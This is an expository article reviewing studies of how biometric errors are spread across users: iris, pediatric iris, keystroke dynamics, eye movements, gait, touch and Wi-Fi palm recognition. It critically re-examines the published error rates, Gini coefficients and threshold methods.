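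Daugman and Downing avoided the problem by switching off the normalisation and keeping only comparisons that used between 906 and 916 bits, which needed no adjustment. This left about 4% of the comparisons, or 4 billion. They then dropped every eye with 5,000 or fewer of these comparisons, which left 250,279 eyes.

The researchers then ran an interquantile analysis. They sorted the eyes by mean distance and plotted the distributions at points along the ranking, such as the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles. To isolate the effect of the mean, they chose eyes with a spread close to the median where possible. They then repeated the analysis with the roles of mean and spread reversed. The curves between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles nearly coincided, with gaps only at the very ends, so the adjustment had not been hiding a biometric menagerie.

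The researchers also turned these differences into error rates. At a distance of 0.37, the average FMR was about 1 in 1,300. They compared each eye's own rate with that average:

| Eye's false match rate | Share of eyes |
|---|---|
| More than 2 times the average | 12% |
| More than 3 times | 4% |
| More than 5 times | 0.57% |
| More than 10 times | 0.0036% |

They conclude that meaningful departures from the common pattern occur only in eyes that are extreme in both mean and spread, and that these appear to make up less than 1% of the population. That depends on what counts as meaningful. An eye with the average rate and 10,000 comparisons would have about 7.6 false matches. Luck alone would more than double that for about one eye in 200, or one in 25 among eyes with the fewest comparisons. The 12% observed is well above both figures, so eyes do differ, but the differences are mild. If all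 eyes took part in equally many comparisons, the shares in the table imply that the worst 12% of eyes had at least 29% of the false matches. In the earlier phone lock example, 1% of users had half.

This result used a threshold of 0.37, which is far looser than any that operators use. At 0.28, NIST measured an FMR of 1 in 40 billion, so even a study this large would be expected to yield only two or three false matches. Small differences between eyes probably produce larger ratios at strict thresholds, because the false matches then come from further out in the tail.

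The other limit is that the database had one code per eye and no images. Daugman and Downing showed that an extreme code stayed extreme when compared with a different set of strangers. They could not take a new picture of the same eye, so their study does not show whether the extreme cases come from the iris or from the image. They also could not look for goats, which requires at least two codes from the same eye.

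### Why irises behave more evenly than faces

Daugman and Downing credit entropy, the amount of randomness in the pattern. In IrisCodes from different eyes, each pair of bits is as likely to agree as to disagree, even if the eyes belong to identical twins or to one person. Comparing two codes therefore resembles tossing a coin many times. In ten tosses, three or fewer heads come up 17% of the time. In 100 tosses, 30 or fewer come up less than 0.01% of the time. With hundreds of bits, the share that agree is rarely far from one half, whoever's eyes are compared.

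The remaining unevenness fits the same explanation. Eyes with a low mean distance to strangers also tended to have a wide spread, with a correlation of −0.86 between mean and spread. Daugman and Downing speculate that some irises have less random patterns, which would be like tossing fewer coins and would explain both.

Faces have no such protection, since they all share the same basic layout and relatives have similar features. Poor image quality also affects face matching differently. Blur makes the bits of an IrisCode more random, which moves it away from its owner's other codes but no closer to a stranger's. A bad iris picture can therefore create a goat but not normally a lamb, unless two pictures share something like a reflection of the same bright window. In the 2013 study, by contrast, blurring face pictures changed their match scores against strangers in all four systems.

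Daugman and Downing also calculated how large a group must be before it is more likely than not to contain a false match, roughly √(1.386/FMR) people. For face recognition they assumed an FMR of 1 in 1,000, which gives 38 people. At one in a million the group would need about 1,180 people, and at the iris rate of 1 in 40 billion about 235,000. The formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of matching, which holds better for irises than for faces. Twins are an exception for faces, and NIST (2022) published a separate report on them.

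Sorting people by entropy may also be more stable than sorting them by scores. Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti found that the animals in signature recognition depended on the matcher. In earlier work, they had grouped writers by the entropy of their signatures, and those groups kept their relative performance across numerous matchers and several databases.

Classifying people by scores alone is less stable, even for irises. *The Biometric Menagerie: A Fuzzy and Inconsistent Concept* (2012), based on a University of Bath image collection, found that who counted as a wolf, lamb, goat or sheep changed with the settings of the recognition system.

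### The same children for nine years

Researchers need repeated pictures of the same eyes to tell whether anyone stays hard to recognise by iris. In *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025) followed 276 children in Potsdam, New York, who joined between the ages of 4 and 12. They photographed the children's eyes about every six months, with a gap during the pandemic, and compared each later picture with those from the child's first session. They ran two matchers, the commercial VeriEye and the open-source OpenIris, on 45,927 pairs of pictures of the same eye.

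At least one matcher failed on 164 of the pairs, and all 164 came from 26 children, or 9.4% of the group. (The paper's discussion section gives 203 failures.) If the 164 failures had been spread at random, they would have affected about 124 children. Venkataswamy and colleagues conclude that failures cluster in children with "persistent acquisition challenges".

The comparison with 124 is misleading, however, because one bad picture spoils several pairs, as with fingerprints. The team aimed for four pictures of each eye per session, so a single blurred picture from a later session could fail against all four from the first. If all the failures came in such blocks of four, they would come from 41 bad pictures, which chance would spread over about 38 children. The actual number of children, 26, is still lower, but the gap is much smaller. A bad picture from the first session would spoil even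 more pairs.

Other findings also suggest that the failures came from the pictures. Most involved blur, half-closed eyes, hair or eyelashes. Children who failed in one session often succeeded in a later one, and elapsed time had little effect.

The two matchers often disagreed about which pairs were difficult:

| Pairs on which | VeriEye alone was wrong | OpenIris alone was wrong | Both were wrong |
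|---|---|---|---|
| The same eye failed to match | 20 | 92 | 52 |
| Different children's eyes matched | 82 | 92 | 3 |

Both matchers wrongly rejected the same 52 pairs, whereas fewer than one shared failure would be expected if they failed independently. Venkataswamy and colleagues nevertheless take the false non-matches as a sign that the matchers fail for largely independent reasons, because the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated among the failing pairs. The 52 shared failures had the poorest images, and a very poor image is difficult for any matcher. Many of the other failures reflect a weakness of one program. In 29 of the pairs that only OpenIris rejected, it had failed to find the edge of the pupil, although the images were generally acceptable.

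The false matches are different. Both matchers falsely matched only three of the 177 pairs, and image quality did not predict the false matches. An iris doppelgänger is therefore nearly always specific to one matcher, so requiring both matchers to agree would eliminate almost all of these errors.

The threshold also created goats. With the default setting for adults, OpenIris rejected 2.65% of the children's same-eye pairs. When the researchers chose a threshold from the children's own data, keeping the FMR at about 1 in 1,000, it rejected 0.29%, so the default setting had caused about nine in ten of the failures. The improvement might be a little smaller in a new group, because the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same data.

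Yet the children did differ in a lasting way. About 65% of the variation in match scores was between children rather than between pictures of the same child. As with the flight crews' fingerprints, most of the lower scorers were still comfortably above the threshold. Some of this difference may come from the enrolment pictures, because all of a child's scores depended on the same first session. Children who enrolled at 10 to 12 scored about half a standard deviation better than those who enrolled at 4 or 5, who fidget more and are harder to photograph. Venkataswamy and colleagues recommend that children enrolled before 7 have new enrolment pictures taken once, at 10 to 12.

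## Keystrokes: the worst fifth of 736 typists

In the study of children's irises, choosing a better threshold for the whole group removed about nine in ten of one matcher's failures. In their typing study, Karim and colleagues gave each person their own threshold. They also ranked the 736 typists by error rate, which shows who still caused errors with individual thresholds.

The system keeps checking who is typing after login. It measures only timing, such as how long each key stays down and how long the typist takes to reach the next one, and ignores what people write.

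### Twelve questions, twice

The typists were mostly students and faculty at Louisiana Tech University. Each came to two sessions in 2012, up to 19 days apart, and answered twelve questions per session, writing at least 300 characters per answer. They were asked, for example, about their favourite season and how they would draw a landscape. They typed whatever came to mind, averaging about 5,000 keystrokes per session.

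The system built each person's template from 3,300 keystrokes of the first session. Karim and colleagues used the rest of that session to set thresholds and the second session for testing. For each user, they used the typing of 30 randomly chosen other people as impostor data for setting thresholds, and that of a different 30 for testing.

They used seven kinds of timing, including the time a key is held down, the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next, and the hold time grouped by the next key. Five matching algorithms compared each kind of timing with the template, giving 35 combinations, each of which voted to accept or reject. An optimisation procedure then assigned a weight to every vote. The best single combination had a half total error rate (HTER) of 7.1%, and the weighted vote reduced it to 1.06%. They combined the votes partly because a person's results can differ a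 lot from one algorithm to another.

The system makes its first decision after 550 keystrokes, which take an average typist about 200 seconds. After that, it replaces the oldest 55 keystrokes with 55 new ones and decides again, about every 20 seconds of typing.

### Who made the errors

With personal thresholds, 160 of the 736 typists (21.7%) had no errors, and 66.4% did better than average. The means for each fifth of the typists show where the errors were concentrated.

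| Users, ranked by HTER | Mean HTER | Share of the summed HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 0.33% | 6–7% |
| Third | 0.63% | 12% |
| Fourth | 1.22% | 23–24% |
| Worst fifth | 2.9–3.1% | 57–59% |

The worst fifth's mean error rate is a range because the published figures do not quite agree. Karim and colleagues report 2.91%, but it would have to be about 3.1% for the means of the five fifths to average 1.06%.

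Only three users had an HTER above 10%, and together they account for about 6% of the summed error. The other 144 or so in the worst fifth averaged just under 3%. So the errors are concentrated in a fairly large group of people who do two or three times worse than average, unlike in a system where 1% of people always fail.

An HTER can also come from either false rejections or false accepts. If a user in the worst fifth had an HTER of 2.9%, all from false rejections, their false reject rate (FRR) would be 5.8%. At one decision every 20 seconds, that is about ten false alarms per hour of typing. If the same HTER came from false accepts, the user would never notice a problem, but nearly 6% of the decisions about impostors at their keyboard would be wrong. Karim and colleagues ranked users by HTER alone, so their worst fifth mixes goats with lambs.

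### How much of this chance would produce

Each user's error rate is based on fewer decisions than one might expect from the size of the study. With 5,000 keystrokes in the second session, the system makes about (5,000 − 550)/55 + 1, or 82, decisions about the rightful user. At the average FRR of 1.3%, the average user should have about 1.1 false rejections. The system also makes about 2,460 decisions about the 30 impostors, and about 20 of those should be false accepts at the average false accept rate (FAR) of 0.8%.

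Even if every user had the same two error rates and all decisions were independent, the worst fifth would have about 40% of the summed error, and around 60% of users would do better than average. The observed figures are higher, at 57–59% and 66%.

But the decisions are far from independent. Each keystroke is part of ten successive decisions, so one odd stretch of typing can cause a run of errors. The second session contains only about nine non-overlapping stretches of 550 keystrokes. If each stretch passed or failed as a whole, the expected number of failures per person would be 0.12, and chance alone would concentrate all the false rejections in about 11% of users.

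There were 160 typists with no false accepts, which suggests that errors come in runs, that people differ, or both. If decisions were independent and everyone had the same error rate, hardly anyone would have none, because the expected number was 20 each. An impostor who happens to type like a particular user will probably be accepted many times in a row, and most users may not have had such an impostor among their 30.

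Chance alone could therefore give the worst fifth anywhere from 40% to well over 59% of the errors, so their share cannot show whether some people are harder to recognise. Karim and colleagues released their data, so others could run a split-half test on the second session, though someone who did badly in both halves might just have been tired that day.

Measuring one person's error rate takes a very large number of decisions. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derived a rule of thumb in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* that the number of comparisons needed to be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within 10% of the true value is about 370 divided by that rate. For an FRR of 1.3%, that is about 28,000. The 736 typists together supplied about 60,000 genuine decisions, which would be plenty for the average if they were independent. For a single typist, 28,000 decisions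 at 20 seconds each would take more than 150 hours. The rule assumes independent comparisons, and Fallahi and colleagues warn that it may mislead when a few people supply most of the samples, so the real requirement is higher still.

### Three ways to set a threshold

Karim and colleagues compared three methods. Each sets a separate threshold for each of the 35 combinations, and each aims for the lowest HTER.

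The population method uses everybody's scores to pick one threshold per combination, so the whole system has 35. The user-specific method tries every value between one user's lowest and highest scores and keeps the best. It does this for each combination, so 736 users have 25,760 thresholds.

The third, called K-Chen after a method from speaker recognition, is a hybrid:

T = b(μ′ + aσ′) + (1 − b)μ

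Here μ is the user's mean score against their own template, and μ′ and σ′ are the mean and standard deviation of impostors' scores against it. The constants a and b come from the population and are the same for everyone. Suppose a is 2, b is 0.5, and impostors score 20 on average with a standard deviation of 5. A user with a mean score of 80 gets a threshold of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55, and one with a mean score of 60 gets 45.

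| Thresholds | FAR | FRR | Average HTER | Highest HTER of any user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the population | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 47% |
| K-Chen hybrid | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 22% |
| One per user | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 18% |

(The published table prints the HTER again in the FRR column for the first two methods. The FRRs here follow from the other two figures.)

Moving from population thresholds to the hybrid halves false rejections, and moving from there to fully personal thresholds has little further effect on them but halves false accepts. On average, then, the personal method did not make access easier for difficult typists by letting in more strangers. However, it minimises the sum of the two error rates without limiting either, so it may give an individual a threshold with a high FAR if that threshold has the lowest sum.

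The three methods' lists of the worst 20% of users overlapped considerably, but the order differed. Under the population and hybrid methods, the two worst users were subjects 1070 and 1974. Under the personal method, they were subjects 485 and 1515, with HTERs of 18% and 14.7%. All three methods were tested on the same typing from the second session, so the overlap does not show that these people would do badly on another day.

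Personal thresholds gave the best result for 572 users. For the other 164, or 22%, at least one other method did better. Karim and colleagues suggest choosing the method person by person. The test results cannot show how much this would help, because each user has only about one expected false rejection, and the method that looks best for someone often does so by chance. An operator would have to choose using earlier data, and would sometimes choose wrongly.

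### The typist who pressed random keys

Subject 1070 had an HTER of 47% under the population's thresholds, clearly because this person mostly typed strings such as "GHGGGGHG" instead of answering the questions.

For subject 1070, the FAR was zero and the FRR was 94%. The printed HTER, 0.470760234, is half of 161/171, so the system evidently rejected the account's owner in 161 of 171 decisions, making the account almost unusable. Karim and colleagues call this HTER of 47% essentially equivalent to random guessing, but a system that guessed would have accepted about half of the impostors.

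Mechanical typing probably has a rhythm unlike anyone else's, which would put the scores on the wrong side of a threshold that suited ordinary typists. But the typing was consistent, and the HTER dropped below 15% once the threshold was based on subject 1070's own scores. In this respect subject 1070 resembles the phantom in the voice example, who had a personal equal error rate (EER) of zero.

Few typists will behave like this in real use. Others may have an unusual rhythm for good reasons, such as an injured hand or an unfamiliar keyboard layout, and a single threshold could lock them out too.

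### What a personal threshold costs

Dunstone and Yager warned that setting a personal threshold takes many genuine samples, and this study had few. After 3,300 keystrokes went into the template, the average typist had between 1,500 and 1,900 left from the first session, enough for about 18 to 26 overlapping decisions or about three separate stretches of text. With 25 genuine scores, each score on the wrong side of a candidate threshold adds four percentage points to the estimated FRR. Someone who typed only the required 3,600 keystrokes had 300 left, too few for even one decision.

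Enrolment is also slow, since 5,000 keystrokes take about half an hour at the average typing speed. The operator needs typing samples from other people as well, to act as impostors. The hybrid method needs less data because it uses only averages and a standard deviation from each user, which stabilise with less typing than the exact point where two sets of scores cross.

The threshold can also go out of date. Karim and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when the sessions were up to seven days apart, but had too little data to judge longer gaps. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, followed 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords four times each, once a week for eight weeks. For every week between enrolment and use, the share of wrong decisions rose by 1.7 percentage points. Over seven weeks, the EERs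 of the four matchers rose from 15–27% to 26–37%. The rates are high partly because a password has only 6 to 12 characters, compared with 550 keystrokes in the Louisiana system.

Parkinson and colleagues reset the threshold for each interval, using other people's typing after the same number of weeks. The 1.7 points therefore remain even when an operator keeps the common threshold up to date, and a threshold set once would probably do worse. The study did not test personal thresholds, but if typing drifts this quickly, an operator using them would have to keep collecting samples from every user and make sure that none came from someone who had taken over the session.

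Another remedy is to change the template instead of the threshold. *Analysis of Doddington Zoo Classification for User Dependent Template Update* proposes updating each user's typing template according to the user's animal class.

### Averages that are too stable

Karim and colleagues split the typists into seven groups of 100 and one of 36 to show that the average HTER does not depend on which typists are tested. The group averages range from 1.04% to 1.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points.

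The published averages vary much less than those of random groups would. The means for the five fifths imply that individual users' HTERs have a standard deviation of at least 1 percentage point. Averages over random groups of 100 users should therefore vary by about 0.1 points (1 divided by the square root of 100), six times as much as the published averages do. Fewer than one random division in a thousand would produce averages this even.

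Single users also show the problem. Subject 485, with an HTER of 18%, adds 0.18 points to the average of any group of 100, and subject 1515 adds nearly 0.15. But the highest group average is only 0.02 points above the overall average. The other 99 people in subject 485's group would have to have unusually low error rates, by just the right amount to keep the group's average that close to the overall average.

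The paper does not describe how the groups were formed. If someone balanced them by error rate, or if each figure is an average over many random draws, the small spread is unsurprising and does not show how much a new group of 100 would differ. A second column, which gives the HTER for 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 736 users, adds no information because its entries are running averages of the first column.

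Other results in the same paper suggest that average error rates vary with the typists and the text. Gunetti and Picardi had reported an FRR below 5% and an FAR below 0.005% for their algorithms on 205 typists. When Karim and colleagues ran the same technique on their own data, both rates were about 6.6%.

### Larger tests, fewer scores per person

The largest keystroke tests now include thousands of typists. Several report two error rates, one with a single threshold for everyone and one with the best threshold for each person, so the difference seems to measure how much people vary.

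*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an ongoing competition that uses typing collected online by Aalto University in Finland. The test set has 15,000 people who typed on desktop keyboards and 5,000 who typed on phones. In *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023), Momeni and BabaAli trained a neural network on 30,000 people from the desktop collection and tested it on others. *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* (2009) is an early example of the same comparison.

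| Test | Measure | One threshold for all | One per person | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | HTER | 2.31% | 1.06% | 54% |
| Stragapede and colleagues, desktop | EER | 3.33% | 0.77% | 77% |
| Stragapede and colleagues, phone | EER | 3.61% | 1.03% | 71% |
| Momeni and BabaAli | EER | 0.134% | 0.019% | 86% |
| *Keystroke Dynamics Authentication For Collaborative Systems* | EER | 9.78% | 4.28% | 56% |

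Of the figures in the table, an operator could expect to reproduce only those from Karim and colleagues, who set thresholds on one session and measured errors on the next. An EER uses the threshold that works best on the same scores used to measure the errors. This matters little when thousands of people share one threshold, but a lot when a threshold is fitted to one person's few scores.

Each person in the competition has ten genuine scores and 20 impostor scores. Suppose that all typists were equally easy to recognise, with scores following the same two bell curves, and that a common threshold gave an EER of 3.33%. For nearly two in three of them, the lowest genuine score would be above the highest impostor score by luck alone. A threshold chosen after seeing the scores would separate the two sets perfectly, giving these typists a personal EER of zero. Much of the drop to 0.77% would therefore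 appear even if typists did not differ.

Stragapede and colleagues found that the best systems gained most from personal thresholds. Chance would also produce that pattern, because the fewer errors a system makes, the more often a person's few genuine and impostor scores happen not to overlap.

Momeni and BabaAli give the personal figure in their abstract, where a reader might mistake it for the error rate of a working system. They had five test sentences per person. Later, they explain that they chose each person's threshold by trying different values on that person's data, and that doing so in practice would need a substantial number of enrolment samples, which many applications lack.

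Each typist's 15 sentences in the Aalto data came from one sitting on one device. Even a perfect measurement of the differences between typists would include differences between their keyboards, and it could not show which typists would have high error rates a week later.

The competition's average is nonetheless very precise, and newer studies still tend to report only an average. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapted typing profiles from phones to tablets for 114 people. It pooled all the scores into one EER of 14.2% and suggested an analysis by type of user as future work. The data would support a rough version of that analysis. Each person had about 18 genuine test samples, so at that error rate we would expect about 2.6 false rejections per person, and by chance alone the worst fifth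 of users would have somewhat under 40% of them.

### Do the same typists stay difficult?

In one small result from the 2009 study, failures look evenly spread across users. At the end of the last session, each user tried to log in three times. Half succeeded every time, 35% succeeded twice, 15% succeeded once, and nobody failed all three, for an average failure rate of about 22%. If each attempt had independently had a 22% chance of failing, 48% of users would have succeeded three times, 40% twice, 11% once and 1% never. These figures are close to the actual results, but three attempts in one session would reveal only large differences between people.

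Parkinson and colleagues measured the differences between people directly, using a statistical model that separates the effects of the person, the password and the passing weeks. They estimated a variance between participants of 0.003, or a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. The average error rate was around 26%, so if the rates follow a bell curve, the worst fifth of participants had a rate of about 34% and accounted for only about 26% of the errors. Most of the decisions concerned impostors, so these figures describe lambs more than goats. The errors are spread much more evenly than in the Louisiana result, mainly because a password gives so little information that the system does badly for everyone.

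For the same reason, the averaging method made little difference. Giving every participant equal weight instead of pooling all the attempts changed no EER by more than 1.7 points and left the ranking of the four matchers the same.

Migdal, Magotti and Rosenberger (2021), in *Classifying Biometric Systems Users among the Doddington Zoo*, asked whether a typist keeps the same label when the text changes. They used data from 110 people in France and Norway, who typed each of five well-known passphrases ten times in each of two hand positions. For every person and passphrase, they built templates from different sets of three samples and measured how well each template distinguished its owner from everyone else. They labelled the 70% of users with the best average results as sheep. Of the rest, they labelled those whose results varied most between templates as lambs, up to a tenth of all users,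 and the others as goats. Each person then had five labels, one per passphrase.

On average, about 80% of a person's labels agreed with that person's most common one, which Migdal and colleagues consider a good result. But the chance baseline is high because most people are sheep. Labels assigned at random in proportions of 70%, 20% and 10% would give about 72% agreement, so the typists were more consistent than chance by only about eight percentage points out of a possible 28.

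They got nearly the same 80% with each of three matching algorithms, and take this to confirm that a user's label does not depend on the algorithm. It does not confirm this, because three algorithms could each label people consistently across the five passphrases and still disagree about who the goats are. Comparing the labels that each person gets from different algorithms would settle the question, and the data for this already exist.

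## Eye movements, gait, touch and Wi-Fi: when a better average means less even errors

The Louisiana typing system makes a new decision about every 20 seconds, and repeated checks change what an average false accept rate (FAR) means. An impostor who passes one check will usually fail a later one, unless he behaves so much like the owner that he passes them all. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017), by Simon Eberz and three co-authors, examines the difference between these two cases. Continuous authentication means checking who is using a device throughout a session instead of only at login. The researchers measured how errors were distributed in 16 datasets of eye movements, walking, touchscreen swipes and mouse movements. Eberz's thesis contains the full results.

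### Random and systematic errors

Suppose five colleagues all use each other's computers, without trying to imitate the owners. That makes 20 pairs of impostor and owner. In the first table, the errors are random, and every impostor has a 10% chance of passing each check.

| Impostor | Ann's computer | Bob's | Cal's | Dee's | Eve's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bob | 10% | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
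| Cal | 10% | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |
| Dee | 10% | 10% | 10% | – | 10% |
| Eve | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | – |

In the second table the errors are systematic.

| Impostor | Ann's computer | Bob's | Cal's | Dee's | Eve's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bob | 100% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cal | 0% | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Dee | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Eve | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

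The average FAR is 10% in both cases. With random errors, one impostor in ten passes the first check, one in 100 passes two checks and one in 1,000 passes three. With systematic errors, 18 of the 20 impostors fail the first check, but Bob can use Ann's computer for as long as he likes, and Eve can do the same with Cal's.

A separate FAR for each owner would partly hide this. Ann's would be 25%, although three of her four colleagues never get in. Eberz evidently calculated the Gini coefficient for false accepts over pairs of user and impostor, because it reaches 0.96 in tests with ten people. Over ten users it could not exceed 0.9, but ten people make 90 such pairs. In the example above, the coefficient over the 20 pairs is 0 for the first table and 0.9 for the second. Readers can seldom calculate it for a published system, since only two of the 25 papers that Eberz reviewed printed the full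 grid of users and impostors.

For false rejects, by contrast, Eberz suggests that concentrating errors in a few users may even be desirable. With one check a minute for eight hours and an average false reject rate (FRR) of 1%, each user gets about five false alarms a day if the errors are spread evenly. If instead 1% of users always fail, nobody else is interrupted, but the operator has to find those users and give them another way to prove who they are.

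### Results by trait

The impostors in these tests were all other volunteers. The eye movement data come from a camera-based tracker that followed people's gaze while they worked at a screen. One set covers 30 people, and a smaller one covers ten people who read, wrote, browsed the web and watched two videos. In the first gait dataset, 14 people walked a straight 300-metre path and back with a phone strapped to one calf. The second, from other researchers, has 24 people with a phone in the hand. The touch data are swipes by 41 people. The mouse data come from volunteers who clicked on a red rectangle that kept moving around a grid, some on their own computers and others on a laboratory computer.

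| Dataset | Equal error rate | Gini, false accepts | Gini, false rejects | Highest FAR of any pair | Pairs always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements, same session | 6.9% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 100% | 2% |
| Eye movements, two weeks apart | 8.4% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 100% | 1% |
| Eye movements, reading | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 21% | 0% |
| Eye movements, writing | 4.8% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 93% | 0% |
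| Gait, phone on calf | 8.4% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 96% | 0% |
| Gait, phone in hand | 28.4% | 0.59 | – | 100% | 12% |
| Touch | 3.0% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 40% | 0% |
| Mouse, own computer | 9.2% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 100% | 2% |
| Mouse, laboratory computer | 10.0% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 100% | 2% |

Eberz concludes that eye movements are prone to systematic errors and that touch errors are more random. The touch errors may be spread more evenly across users than they look, because at an error rate of 3%, chance alone would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.55 if each person had made about 30 attempts.

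The false rejects in the same-session eye movement test were too concentrated to be due to chance. The system had no false rejects for 93% of the users, which is all but two of about 30 people. Since the average FRR was 7%, it must have rejected those two almost every time, and no user had an individual rate close to 7%.

Eberz suspects poor calibration of the eye tracker or too much head movement. After two weeks the average error rate had hardly changed, but the errors had spread to more users. The system now falsely rejected about a quarter of the users, on average about a third of the time.

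### Why a low Gini coefficient can go with a dangerous system

A pair's FAR cannot exceed 100%, so the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 minus the average FAR. If the average FAR is 28%, the most uneven result possible is that 28% of pairs always produce a false accept and the rest never do, which gives a coefficient of 0.72.

This is why one cell in the table is empty. The thesis gives 0.87 for false rejects in the handheld gait data, the same value as for the other gait dataset, but a coefficient that high is impossible when the FRR is 28% or more.

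The limit also makes systems with high error rates look more even than they are. The handheld gait data have the lowest coefficient for false accepts in the study, 0.59, yet about 66 of the 552 pairs that 24 people can form (12%) always passed. The error rates are high partly because most people walked slowly in the half of the recording used for training and faster in the half used for testing. The reading task has one of the highest coefficients, 0.95, but its most successful impostor passed only 21% of the checks. If the checks are independent, that impostor's chance of passing five in a row is about 1 in 2,400.

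The share of pairs that the system always accepts better reflects the risk of an undetected intruder. Eberz found this measure too sensitive because most datasets have few samples per person, so a single sample can decide whether a pair counts. Measuring it would take a longer test, but a security manager would want to know this share.

### The pupil feature

According to the study, a feature can lower the average error rate while making the system less secure. Its example is pupil diameter, one of the most distinctive features in the eye movement data.

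Pupil size varies with light, but each person has a fairly stable baseline. Suppose Ann and Cal both have small pupils and Bob has large ones. Adding pupil size to the system separates Bob from the other two, though other features may already have done so. It does nothing to separate Ann from Cal, and may make them harder to tell apart, because they now match on a feature that is heavily weighted and hardly changes during a session.

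Eberz ran the system with and without the pupil feature, at three intervals between enrolment and testing. The fifth column gives the highest Gini coefficient possible at each error rate.

| Test | Pupil feature | Equal error rate | Gini, false accepts | Highest possible | Pairs always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | No | 19.8% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 9% |
| Same session | Yes | 6.9% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 2% |
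| Later session | No | 17.1% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 3% |
| Later session | Yes | 8.0% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2% |
| Two weeks later | No | 17.5% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 5% |
| Two weeks later | Yes | 8.4% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1% |

In all three tests, the feature cut the equal error rate (EER) by more than half and raised the Gini coefficient, which is consistent with the claim. But in the same-session test, the coefficient was close to its limit with and without the feature, so it rose mainly because the limit rose. In the other two tests, the coefficient rose more than its limit did, so the remaining errors were somewhat more concentrated in a few users.

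More concentrated errors do not make a system less secure if there are far fewer of them. The share of pairs in which the impostor always passed fell in all three tests. Thirty people form 870 pairs of impostor and target, so in the same-session test the number that always passed fell from about 78 to about 17. The totals do not show which pairs these were, so the feature may have made a few harmless pairs always pass, as the reasoning predicts, but it evidently removed many more always-passing pairs than it added.

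Multiplying the average by (1 + G), where G is the Gini coefficient, gives the expected error rate of the worse of two pairs picked at random. This figure rises when errors are more frequent or more uneven. In the same-session test, adding the pupil feature lowers it from 35% (0.198 × 1.77) to 13% (0.069 × 1.92). In the other two tests, it falls from about 30% to 15% or 16%.

*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* says only that optimising the average can sometimes lower security. The pupil data do not show a case where it did, though the claim could still be true of other features.

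### Touch data from 470 people

Where the thesis gives a number, the datasets in the 2017 study had between 10 and 41 people. Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022), in *Common Evaluation Pitfalls in Touch-Based Authentication Systems*, tested whether groups this small give reliable results. They paid 470 people to scroll through a mock news feed and swipe through picture galleries on their own iPhones for up to 31 days, and collected nearly 1.2 million swipes. They then drew 1,000 random groups of participants at each of several sizes, trained the system on each group and calculated an EER for every user.

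Georgiev and colleagues found an average EER of 9.14% with 40 people, the median size of the 30 touch studies they reviewed, and 8.41% with 400. The spread in error rates between users shrank by more than the lower average would explain, and there were fewer extreme cases. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to training. The system learns to recognise one user by comparing that person's swipes with other people's, and a larger group provides more varied examples for comparison. They note that this challenges the earlier work on error distributions, because the measured unevenness depends partly on the number of participants.

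In the full dataset, the average EER was 8.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.57 percentage points between users. The Gini coefficient cannot exceed the standard deviation divided by (√3 × the mean), so here it is at most 0.38. That is well below the coefficients in the 2017 study, but the figures are not directly comparable. Each user's EER assumes the best threshold for that person and averages over all impostors, so one impostor who always gets in would barely affect it.

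### Twenty hands above a Wi-Fi receiver

In November 2025, *SoK* made a broader claim than the 2017 study, that there is a fundamental trade-off between a low average error rate and errors spread evenly across users. Its evidence comes from recognising palms with Wi-Fi. A hand near a receiver absorbs and reflects part of the radio signal, in a pattern across frequencies that depends on the hand's size, shape and tissue. Wi-Fi equipment already measures such changes to correct for them.

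The data come from *HandPass* (Trindade, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). Ten men and ten women aged 18 to 63 held their right hands over an acrylic box containing a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Each person did this five times, for five seconds each time, and each capture recorded about 5,500 data packets. *SoK* cut the captures into windows of 50 packets and trained six kinds of classifier to tell whose hand each window came from.

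The neural network had the lowest FRR, 0.50%, with Gini coefficients of 0.55 for false accepts and 0.41 for false rejects. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an FRR of 0.91% and a Gini coefficient of 0.40 for both types of error. *SoK* concludes that the neural network achieves its better average by concentrating the risk on a minority of users, and rates only the random forest as ready for production.

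### How many errors each person had

The Gini coefficient rises by chance when errors are rarer, so the comparison depends on the number of errors per person. A capture yields about 110 windows of 50 packets if the windows do not overlap. The researchers used four captures per person for training and cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, and kept the fifth for a final test.

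The published errors almost certainly come from the four captures, about 440 windows per person. The fifth capture alone would give the neural network only about 11 errors among 20 people. Even if each error fell on a different person, the coefficient would be 0.45, higher than the reported 0.41.

Each person had 440 windows, of which an average of 2.2 were falsely rejected with the neural network and 4.0 with the random forest. The average numbers of false accepts were the same. For every classifier, the FRR is about 19 times the FAR, as expected when a system assigns each window to one of 20 people, because every misclassified window counts as a false reject for its owner and a false accept for someone else.

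The last column gives the approximate chance baseline for 20 people.

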